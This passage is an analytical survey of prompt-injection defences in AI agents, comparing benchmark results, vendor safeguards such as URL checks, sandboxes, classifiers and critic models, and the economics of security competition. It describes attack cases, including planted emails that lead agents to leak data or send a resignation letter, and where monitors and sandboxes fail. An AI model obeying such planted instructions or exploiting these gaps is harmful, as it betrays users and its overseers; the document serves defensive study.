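The results are good evidence that resistance to known kinds of attack has improved. On the same Gray Swan attacks, Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 at every number of attempts Anthropic reports in its text. The improvements in all three of Anthropic's own settings were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

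None of these results isolates the effect of an architectural change in the network, because a new model typically differs from the previous one in size, data and training. If Opus 5 contained a source label like the ones academic researchers have tested, no one could tell from its attack success rate. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to scaling up GPT-Red's adversarial training, but its published figures don't separate the effect of that training from the effects of other changes.

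To measure the effect of an architectural change, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same data, one with the change and one without, and let attackers adapt to each. The only comparison like this in Anthropic's card is of one model with and without safeguards. It shows that the safeguards work, but it doesn't test whether a model with a different architecture would need them less.

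A low success rate for collected attacks does not guarantee that a model will resist new ones either. The Gray Swan attacks are a fixed set, chosen because they worked on several existing models, so they leave out attacks that exploit a weakness specific to one model. Nobody revised them after seeing how Opus 5 responded. The defences in The Attacker Moves Second had looked just as strong until someone designed attacks for them. Opus 5 may well resist such attacks better, given that it also did well against Shade, but only new attempts by capable attackers can show that.

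### What resistance costs in ordinary tasks

An attack success rate doesn't measure whether a model that resists injection still does what the user asked. Suppose a user wants a translation of an email in which their accountant asks for two missing receipts. The assistant shouldn't look for the receipts, but it must include the request in the translation. An assistant that omitted anything phrased as an instruction would get a perfect security score but produce an incomplete translation.

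In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), Hermon, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Amazon built a benchmark to detect such omissions. They planted questions in documents so that the output would show whether a model had followed the question, omitted it or processed it as data. For example, a user asks for a list of the universities in a text that contains a planted question about which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the question, one that lists Stanford with the other universities has treated it as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it.

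Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, reasoning settings and defences on 1,168 benchmark cases in translation, editing, extraction and counting. Each case contains a question. They define security as the share of cases in which the model doesn't follow the question, and fidelity as the share in which it doesn't ignore the question.

No combination did well on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. SecAlign's training raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Among the commercial models, which newer ones have since replaced, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% for security and 67.7% for fidelity, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.4% and 90.4%. Larger Claude models were more secure than smaller ones but omitted more. More reasoning mostly improved security, by an average of 12.6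 points at the highest of three levels, and barely changed fidelity.

This study also compares the same base model with and without architectural defences, which the system cards do not do. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. DefensiveTokens is a defence that adds a few special tokens to the input.

| Defence | Followed the question | Ignored it | Processed it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
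| None | 49.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 |
| Rotation (*ASIDE*) | 5.7 | 24.7 | 39.6 |
| Added vector (Wu and colleagues) | 14.0 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| SecAlign | 0.7 | 26.1 | 67.0 |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9 | 53.7 | 37.7 |

The rows don't add up to 100 because a model can both answer a question and process it, and some outputs fit none of the categories. Both architectural defences made the model much less likely to answer the planted question. A model that handled the question as data should also have processed it more often, but with the rotation the model did so less often than with no defence. With the added vector, this model processed the question slightly more often than with no defence, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so slightly less often. SecAlign, which changes only the training, did best at both resisting the questions and processing them.

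The result is disappointing for the architectural defences, but not decisive. SecAlign's training includes injected instructions, whereas ASIDE's used only ordinary examples. Training a rotated model on injected instructions as well might produce a better result. The models were also small, and the planted questions were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show which defence would last longest against an adaptive attacker.

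Hermon and colleagues' definition of fidelity somewhat exaggerates the conflict between safety and fidelity. It counts an output as faithful if it doesn't ignore the question, even if it obeys the question or makes no sense. Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5% on fidelity but processed the question correctly in only 57.1% of cases. With SecAlign, that share rose to 70.1%. By this stricter measure, the defence made the model safer and more faithful, although the model also ignored far more questions.

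In a smaller test with 252 tool-use scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. All three would have received a perfect score on an ordinary security test, despite this difference in fidelity. The defences can't fully explain the omissions, since two undefended Llama models had even lower fidelity, at 40.9% and 44.0%.

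How much omission is acceptable depends on the job. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_h the cost of a hijacked agent and C_d the cost of wrongly dropping a harmless passage. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α × C_h, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α) × C_d. It is therefore better to drop it when

α > C_d / (C_d + C_h)

If hijacking an agent that makes payments would do 99 times as much harm as an omission, the agent should drop any passage with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translation tool with no other powers, an omission might do nine times as much harm as a hijack, in which case the tool should keep any passage with less than a 90% chance of being an attack. A single fixed setting can't suit both, so Hermon and colleagues want developers to make the strength of the defence adjustable. They acknowledge that real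 systems have more options than keeping or dropping a passage. A harness could keep the text but remove the agent's ability to act on it.

Better training can also recover some of the capability a model loses to a defence. Hermon and colleagues continued training the 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model to favour processing a planted question over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which they left out of the training, the share of planted questions the model processed correctly rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, while the share it obeyed fell from 1.1% to 0.7%.

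## What developers have built into their products

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all ship some fixed rules that hold even when an attacker has fooled the model. Most of these rules limit one kind of action, such as which web addresses an agent may open or which files it may change. Microsoft also offers developers an experimental version of the Dual LLM pattern. In their posts about these defences, none of the four companies describes a network that represents trusted and untrusted text differently.

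Microsoft divides defences into deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack can't succeed, and probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. A deterministic defence can still be narrow. For example, a rule against loading images from unknown sites stops every leak through such images, but it doesn't stop an attacker from getting the assistant to leak data by email.

Fixed rules also differ in whether they depend on what the agent has read. FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking system, can let an assistant send mail at the user's request and block the same call once a stranger's email has entered the conversation. Most shipped rules can't make this distinction. They are easier to build because the harness doesn't have to track where data came from, but they must either block an action for everyone or allow it for attackers too.

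### OpenAI: limits on outgoing data

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective recent attacks to social engineering, which tricks people into handing over information or access. Outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT in 2025. The planted email looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and claimed the assistant already had permission to process employee records. In a test where the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked 50% of the time. OpenAI finds that input filters usually miss such attacks, because they are as hard to recognise as a lie and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

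OpenAI doesn't expect to ever solve prompt injection completely, as Fortune (2025) reported, so it also tries to limit the damage from successful attacks. It compares this to customer service, where a company lets its staff give refunds but knows that some callers will lie. The company's software caps the refund amount, which limits the loss even when an employee believes the lie.

OpenAI uses source–sink analysis, an established method in software security, to decide where an agent needs such limits. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the invoice example, the stranger's email is the source and the tool that sends mail is the sink. A defence that restricts the sink can work even if the attack goes undetected.

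The ability to open web addresses is another sink. If an attacker gets the agent to open an address that ends in the user's PIN, the owner of the website can read the PIN in the site's logs. Loading an image is enough, and the user may notice nothing. OpenAI's defence is a check called Safe Url, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records public web addresses, as a search engine does.
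2. Before the agent opens an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it.
4. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

The address of a news article would normally pass, but the same address with the user's PIN added to the end would fail because the crawler is very unlikely to have seen it.

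OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker could send data through one of them. A strict list would also cause so many false alarms that users would learn to click through the warnings.

The lookup is a fixed rule, but OpenAI claims only that it prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. The page at a public address may still contain false statements or planted instructions. An agent's choice of page can also reveal private information, as in Costa and colleagues' example, where a visit to a public page discloses a merger.

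The same check covers navigation in OpenAI's Atlas browser and in Deep Research, the company's tool for long web investigations. Applications that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, and the sandbox asks for the user's consent if it detects unexpected communication. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows about fail before these safeguards are needed, because the agent is trained to refuse them. The company gives no figures for how often the later checks are needed.

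Lockdown Mode is a much stricter option. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The mode limits or switches off live web access, images in replies, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages, but no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so a planted instruction can't make ChatGPT send data out by opening a page.

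Lockdown Mode weakens the lethal trifecta by removing most of the agent's ways to communicate with the outside world. This makes it the strongest architectural defence that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT, but it also makes the agent much less useful. The assistant in the invoice example couldn't forward anything unless an administrator had left the mail app switched on. Administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available, so the protection depends partly on their choices.

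OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which it designed for people such as executives and security teams. Other users see an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, including internet access for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The label is only a warning, but developers can restrict Codex to a list of approved sites on the same settings screen.

### Anthropic: filters in the browser and sandboxes for code

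Anthropic mainly describes training and classifiers as the defences for its Chrome extension. It trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injections, and rewards it for recognising them and refusing to comply. In the product, classifiers scan all untrusted content before the model uses it, looking for signs of injection such as hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. If they detect an injection, an intervention changes how Claude behaves.

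Anthropic tested the extension with an attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts at each environment. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent. The models are outdated, but the test separates the effect of the safeguards from that of the model.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
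| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The improved safeguards cut the attack success rate by 80–86% for every model, compared with 5–22% for the original safeguards. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without safeguards cut it by 42%. Better filtering therefore helped more than a better model, at least against known techniques. Attackers with new techniques might succeed more often, and Anthropic considers a success rate of about 1% a meaningful risk.

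Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has more fixed limits. It runs on the developer's own computer, and at first it asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Someone who approves almost everything will probably find it hard to spot the rare request that an attacker caused. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, though, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

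In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox with two boundaries. Commands can change files only within the project's folder, and they can reach the internet only through a separate program that restricts which sites they may contact and asks the user about any new one. The operating system enforces both boundaries, so they don't depend on the model's behaviour. Permission requests fell by 84% with the sandbox, according to company figures that InfoQ (2026) reported.

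Anthropic's claim that sandboxing leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated" is too strong. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing the tools and credentials it needs for its job. If the agent holds a secret and can reach the internet, it can still leak the secret. An attacker could also get the agent to damage the project, since it has permission to change the project's files. McKerchar adds that users have to switch the sandbox on.

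The Claude website isolates code more strongly. It runs each program in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the files on the user's computer.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces many user approvals with the judgement of other models. Anthropic describes two checks. The first scans the web pages, files and other tool results that Claude reads. If something looks like an attack, it adds a warning to the context but still passes the text on. The second is a classifier that compares each proposed action with a set of criteria before the harness carries it out. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it.

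Auto mode can therefore make mistakes that a fixed boundary can't, and Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will miss some attacks. The company says it has put more engineering effort into containing the agent with sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls than into supervising its actions. It also says that many of its most surprising security failures came from containment.

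### Google: a second model and a list of sites

Google Chrome has an agent that clicks and types on web pages. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the agent's planning model is inherently vulnerable to injection because it reads those pages. Google trains the model on known attacks and tells it to prefer the user's instructions to anything on a page. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action before Chrome carries it out.

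The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and gives the planner feedback. After repeated rejections, the planner can hand control back to the user.

Parker writes that the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's design, but it gives weaker protection than they do. Those designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, whereas Chrome lets that model, the planner, read it and shields only the critic. An attacker who fools the planner must still get it to propose an action that the critic will accept. If the user has asked Chrome to pay an invoice, a payment to the attacker's account appears to serve that goal, so the critic may approve it.

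Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. The full design has two lists, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. If the user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might be allowed to read the recipe site and fill a basket on a supermarket's site. Chrome wouldn't show the agent an advertisement from an unrelated site, even if it appeared on a page the agent was reading, and the agent couldn't post the user's data to a third site.

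When the planner proposes visiting a new site, a variant of the critic judges whether the site is relevant and belongs on the lists, which the browser then enforces. This protection therefore combines a model's judgement with a fixed rule. The first version was simpler than the design and tracked only the sites on which the agent could both read and act, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected users' tasks before adding more.

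Several other checks don't depend on a model. Chrome allows addresses written by the model only if they are known and public, much as Safe Url does. It asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a stored password, which the model can't read. The agent also tries to ask permission before making purchases or sending messages, but this is a weaker assurance because it has to recognise when to ask. A classifier also checks every page for injections while the planner works. Google offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who break one of these security boundaries.

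Gemini in Workspace, Google's office software, has a similar mixture of defences. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that controls when users must confirm an action, which web addresses are safe to show, and which tools may run after which others. Restricting the sequence of tools can block a dangerous combination even if each tool is harmless by itself.

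Google also uses the policy engine for quick fixes. When someone finds a new attack, engineers can block a pattern in its text without waiting to retrain a model. Such a rule is deterministic in Microsoft's sense because it always stops text that matches the pattern, but it is not much of an architectural defence because an attacker can rephrase the text.

Gavish says that Google makes longer-lasting repairs by generating variants of each new attack and using them to retrain its filters, revise the filters' prompts and train Gemini. He reports that this has lowered attack success without making Gemini less efficient, but he gives no success rates.

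In Workspace Studio, where companies build automated tasks, Google lets administrators bar Gemini from using protected files in Drive. Because Gemini can't access those files, an injected instruction can't make it quote them, but employees can't use them in automated tasks either.

CaMeL came largely from Google DeepMind, but neither Parker nor Gavish reports that a Google product runs it.

### Microsoft: marked text, filters and FIDES

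Microsoft's Spotlighting changes how untrusted text looks to the model. Microsoft describes three versions:

- Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking adds a special character throughout it, so that a line in an email might become "The^invoice^is^attached".
- Encoding converts the whole text into another format, such as base64, which the model can decode but which looks nothing like the user's request.

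In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Datamarking resembles the learned vectors in Wu and colleagues' design because the mark appears throughout the text. However, it leaves the network unchanged, and the model has to infer the mark's meaning from the prompt. Microsoft therefore classes Spotlighting as probabilistic. It works with existing models without retraining, and Google uses the same kind of technique in Chrome.

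Prompt Shields, a classifier that Microsoft sells to developers, looks for known kinds of injection in several languages. When it flags text, the developer's application has to block the text or respond in some other way. Microsoft's TaskTracker, which the company presents as research, looks for signs of an attack in the model's internal states instead of its text.

Microsoft added some of its fixed rules after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a planted instruction could send out data through the address of an image. Microsoft blocked that route and then looked for similar ones, such as certain links. In Outlook, Copilot can write an email, but the user has to send it. A planted request in the invoice example could therefore affect the draft, but the files would not be sent unless the user missed the problem and pressed send. Companies can also set permissions that keep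 Copilot away from sensitive files.

FIDES was still a research project when Microsoft published this account in July 2025. The version Microsoft released in Agent Framework in May 2026 includes a quarantined model as well as the label checks. According to Microsoft, this model can answer only one question at a time and can't hold a conversation, so it suits jobs like summarising a report better than long investigations. Each use requires another model call, although hiding a long document from the main model saves tokens there.

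### The developers compared

Meta's published defences are mostly for other developers to use. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, cites Meta's work on three of these defences: the SecAlign models, the Rule of Two and the attack-detection classifier Prompt Guard 2. These show what Meta recommends but not how it protects its own assistant.

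The table separates features by what they depend on.

| Developer | Fixed rules | Judgement by a model | Training against injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe Url's address check, Lockdown Mode | The agent's own refusals | Instruction hierarchy, attacks from GPT-Red |
| Anthropic | Claude Code's sandbox, containers on the Claude website | Browser classifiers, both checks in auto mode | Simulated web pages with injections |
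| Google | Public-address check, list of sensitive sites, Workspace policy engine | User Alignment Critic, choice of relevant sites, page classifier | Known attacks and generated variants |
| Microsoft | FIDES (experimental), blocked image leaks, file permissions | Spotlighting, Prompt Shields | None in its account of July 2025 |
| Meta | Rule of Two (advice to developers) | Prompt Guard 2 | SecAlign models |

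### Has anyone adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern?

In August 2026, SC Media published an article by McKerchar claiming that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. The article names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and adds that no version of CaMeL is ready for production. McKerchar wrote it for Sophos, and it was already online by 12 May, at least eight days before Microsoft announced FIDES in Agent Framework.

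Agent Framework is a counter-example to the broadest version of the claim. Once a developer switches FIDES on, the default set-up is a Dual LLM design with labels added, and Microsoft describes it that way. But Agent Framework is a toolkit for building agents, so it isn't comparable to a finished product like Claude Code. Microsoft did not indicate in its announcement how many developers use FIDES.

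GitHub Copilot is on McKerchar's list, and its command-line version has the experimental label checks. But Microsoft doesn't describe a quarantined model for that version, so its design is closer to plain information-flow control than to either pattern. Chrome's critic borrows from both patterns, but Chrome's planner can read untrusted text.

C1, a smaller software vendor, also describes splitting its system into privileged and quarantined agents, and it is monitoring CaMeL as a possible addition.

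By August, the claim was too broad if applied to everything developers could use. But McKerchar's narrower point still seems right, because none of these examples shows any of the five named products running CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern by default.

Microsoft's experience suggests that missing trust labels are a practical obstacle. Agents often connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tools, and most of those tools don't supply labels. Microsoft built a gateway that adds them, but for every tool on a new service, someone has to specify the format of its results, write code that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. To reduce this work, Microsoft suggests that the harness could use descriptions some tools already have. It could always allow a tool that only reads from a closed system, let a tool that contacts the outside world run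 only with public data, and ask the user before running a tool that destroys something. Microsoft also wants to add labels to the standard.

Companies that deploy agents can add some separation without waiting for this. McKerchar recommends "sealed tools". The agent chooses a tool and fills in a few fixed parameters, and a separate program holds the password, makes the call and returns only the result. The agent can't redirect the request because it never writes the web address. For the invoice example, a company could build a tool that forwards an attachment to its accountant and has no field for the recipient. The agent couldn't use that tool to carry out the planted request to send files to a stranger, but it also couldn't use it for a legitimate request to send the invoice to a new accountant. McKerchar found no single project that provides the whole arrangement.

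### What the industry body recommends

The Frontier Model Forum calls its June 2026 brief a preliminary overview based on discussions with security experts, so it is neither a standard nor a commitment by its members. Its clearest advice on prompt injection is that developers shouldn't rely on detection alone, but should also limit an agent's tools and actions with controls outside the model, where planted text can't override them. The Forum recommends adding classifiers because fixed rules alone may make an agent too restricted to be useful.

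It also recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires and asking the user to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions. For riskier uses, it suggests not letting an agent have all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Tools should preferably come from a vetted directory, and companies can test any others in a sandbox before connecting them to real data.

These recommendations closely match what the companies ship. For the model itself, the Forum lists instruction hierarchies and fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning. It doesn't mention source labels inside the network, even as a subject for future research.

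The Forum cites CaMeL as an example of a new design that gives deterministic guarantees, but doesn't recommend that developers adopt it. It slightly overstates CaMeL's abilities by saying that the system can always identify exactly where each piece of data came from. In the invoice example, CaMeL's interpreter couldn't identify which message the accountant's address came from, and Garby and colleagues found leaks that the labels missed.

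The Forum is more cautious about human approval. Several agents working at once can produce more actions than a person can review, and users who approve every request without checking it may create only an illusion of oversight. The Forum wants researchers to explore granting each permission just before the agent needs it and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. That would leave an attacker less time to misuse the permission, but it fits poorly with recurring jobs, such as updating the user's calendar from the inbox every day.

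## Whether competition pushes architectural work aside

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe training, filters and limits on tools, but not a frontier network that marks which text is data. Competition is one possible explanation. The argument goes like this:

1. Architectural defences cost capability, computing power or retraining.
2. Buyers notice what an agent can do more easily than how well it resists attacks.
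3. Part of the harm from a successful attack falls on people other than the developer.
4. A developer that pays for such a defence alone therefore loses ground to its rivals.

The first premise holds better for some designs than for others. CaMeL makes agents complete fewer tasks, while attention gates reduce performance only slightly on most tests. How much in-model designs would reduce performance at frontier scale is unknown. The other premises come from the economics of security.

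### Who pays for insecurity

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security.

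A user whose agent sends private files to a stranger is in a similar position to the British bank customer. The developer may lose some reputation, but the user and anyone else whose data was in the files lose their privacy. Anderson and Moore compare network insecurity to air pollution, because people who connect insecure machines to the internet don't bear all the consequences.

Anderson also explains why buyers may not reward good security. He borrows the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. If 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 are for sale, buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, if buyers can't tell a secure agent from an insecure one, the developer of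 the secure one can't charge enough to recover its costs.

In 2025, buyers of agents had little information about how well the products resisted prompt injection. When OpenAI updated its browser agent that December to resist a new class of attacks, a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Developers have since published many more attack success rates, but buyers still can't compare most of them.

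A VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers found that 34.7% of their organisations had bought and installed dedicated tools for filtering prompts and detecting abuse. Most of the others had no clear plans to buy any. This suggests weak demand, but VentureBeat points out that the survey data don't show why. Some buyers may believe the safeguards built into their models are enough, which would give them a reason to want more secure models.

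Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that the lemons model doesn't fit security because sellers know as little as buyers. It cites a Forrester study in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of how many incidents it had suffered. The objection partly applies to prompt injection. A developer knows how its model did in private tests but not how it will do against attacks not yet invented. The developer can be surer about a fixed rule, such as a ban on mail to unknown addresses, and a buyer could check that rule too. The lemons problem should therefore be less severe for rules in the harness than for trained resistance.

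Anderson also thinks speed matters, because many software products become more useful as more people adopt them and customers find it expensive to switch. Vendors can therefore be rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A platform also needs other companies to build on it, and Anderson argued that compulsory security would have made Windows less attractive to them by making applications harder to write.

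This could put architectural defences at a particular disadvantage. Adversarial training requires nothing from the people who build on a model, whereas CaMeL, FIDES and source labels need them to supply policies or labels. On the other hand, many applications can switch language models more easily than people could abandon Windows. That reduces the advantage of launching first, but also makes it easier for customers to leave if a defence makes the model less capable.

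### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

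If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team settles on

s = μ / (e × n)

unless this exceeds 1, in which case they all take full precautions. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, which raises the chance to 80%. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them.

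The risk also rises when the teams learn one another's capabilities. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, it goes from 50% to 67%, because a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. This result doesn't count against publishing attack success rates, because the model covers only what rivals learn about each other's capabilities. Published rates give buyers information about security, and the model doesn't include buyers.

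The model is only a rough fit for prompt injection. It has one winner and at most one disaster, whereas agent developers sell competing products, suffer many smaller failures and can repair a product after launch. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, and a team would have no reason to omit one that didn't.

### One developer's decision

A simpler model considers a single developer deciding whether to build an architectural defence. Let b be the premium buyers would pay for the defence, l the losses it would save the developer itself, c the cost of building it, and m the market share lost because the agent becomes slower or less capable, all in the same units of money. The developer should invest if

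b + l > c + m

The following numbers are invented for illustration. With b = 2, l = 1, c = 2 and m = 3, the benefits are 3 and the costs are 5, so the developer doesn't invest. Suppose developers then publish comparable attack success rates, buyers can see the difference, and b rises to 5. The benefits are now 6, and the developer invests.

The developer's calculation leaves out harm to others. Suppose the defence would also save users and third parties 4. If it doesn't make the agent less useful, society gains 1 + 4 = 5 for a cost of 2, since b and m only move money between customers and companies. The defence would then be worth building even when the developer has no reason to build it.

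Like better information, greater legal liability or a standard that bound every developer could change the developer's decision. If the law made developers pay for more of the harm, l might rise from 1 to 4, and the benefits would again be 6. If a standard made all rivals accept the same loss of capability, m would be 0, and the benefits of 3 would exceed the cost of 2, provided buyers still paid the premium.

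However, publishing attack success rates gives developers an incentive to lower them by the cheapest means. If that is training rather than architecture, a larger premium will fund more training. Competition would favour architectural defences only if buyers valued a guarantee, or if new attacks kept succeeding against trained models.

The rates also have to be trustworthy. Under the US government's Orange Book scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on, whereas the later Common Criteria lets sellers choose and pay the evaluator. Anderson preferred the Orange Book and argued that the Common Criteria encouraged sellers to look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI both use attacks collected by an outside firm, but they report results on different sets of those attacks.

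### The launch of Atlas

In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. The day after the launch, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a statement that Willison quoted.

Stuckey said Atlas's defences included extensive attack testing, training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, overlapping guardrails, and systems to detect and block attacks. Fortune (2025) also mentions a logged-out mode, in which the agent can't use the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode, which helps the user keep track of the agent on sensitive sites. Social media users still demonstrated successful attacks within days.

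Before Stuckey's statement, Willison thought the main defence seemed to be the user watching everything the agent did. He also questioned OpenAI's aim for people to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague or friend. He would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust, and an agent faces none.

In November, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) said the company was "heavily focused on" the problem. A month later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature made deterministic guarantees challenging. OpenAI had just updated Atlas because the company's automated attacker had found a new class of attacks. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of drafting an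 out-of-office reply.

OpenAI also advised users to stay logged out when a task doesn't need an account, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad requests such as telling the agent to take whatever action their email needs. The advice is sensible, but it leaves part of the work of preventing attacks to users, as VentureBeat observed. OpenAI's admission also raised doubts about whether agents can ever operate safely on the open web, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

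OpenAI clearly knew that prompt injection was unsolved when it launched Atlas. Competition may have been the reason it launched anyway, but the launch doesn't prove that. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has eliminated either, and people still find email worth using. If a complete solution is unlikely ever to exist, a company that waits for one will probably never launch a browser agent.

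The case would be stronger if OpenAI had left out a finished defence to launch Atlas sooner. Lockdown Mode, its strictest set of limits on ChatGPT, arrived about four months after Atlas. That timing fits Anderson's account of companies that ship first and fix later, but OpenAI may have needed those months to build Lockdown Mode, or may have designed it in response to attacks it saw after the launch.

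### Growing used to the risk

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) summarises a related explanation from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation that ignores safety rules without harm comes to see this as normal. Some people partly blame it for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger thinks AI companies are making the same mistake when they let a model's unreliable output trigger important actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax their precautions or stop having people check the output.

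A clean record can be weak evidence of safety. If a company had a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, it would have a 73% chance (0.9³) of getting through three years without one. Its managers might then set l, the loss they expect the defence to prevent, far too low. Willison worries that nobody will care until prompt injection causes real economic harm that makes headlines.

Normalisation of deviance doesn't require competition, since a monopolist can also become complacent. Competition could make it worse, because an agent that keeps stopping for approval looks slow beside one that doesn't. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, replaces many of the user's approvals with a model's judgement. However, users were already approving almost every request, so auto mode may be a response to an ineffective safeguard rather than a sign of complacency.

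### What developers say about their rivals

Anthropic has said that its rivals limit its safety choices, though about risks other than prompt injection. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did, and to pausing development if it couldn't. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause.

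Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy also suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge every frontier developer's case for safety.

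An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and hopes that publishing its goals will make such work harder to neglect.

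These statements support the idea that competition can weaken safety commitments. They're weaker evidence about architectural defences, because the policy doesn't cover prompt injection. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". A company that wants to relax a commitment also has a reason to blame its rivals.

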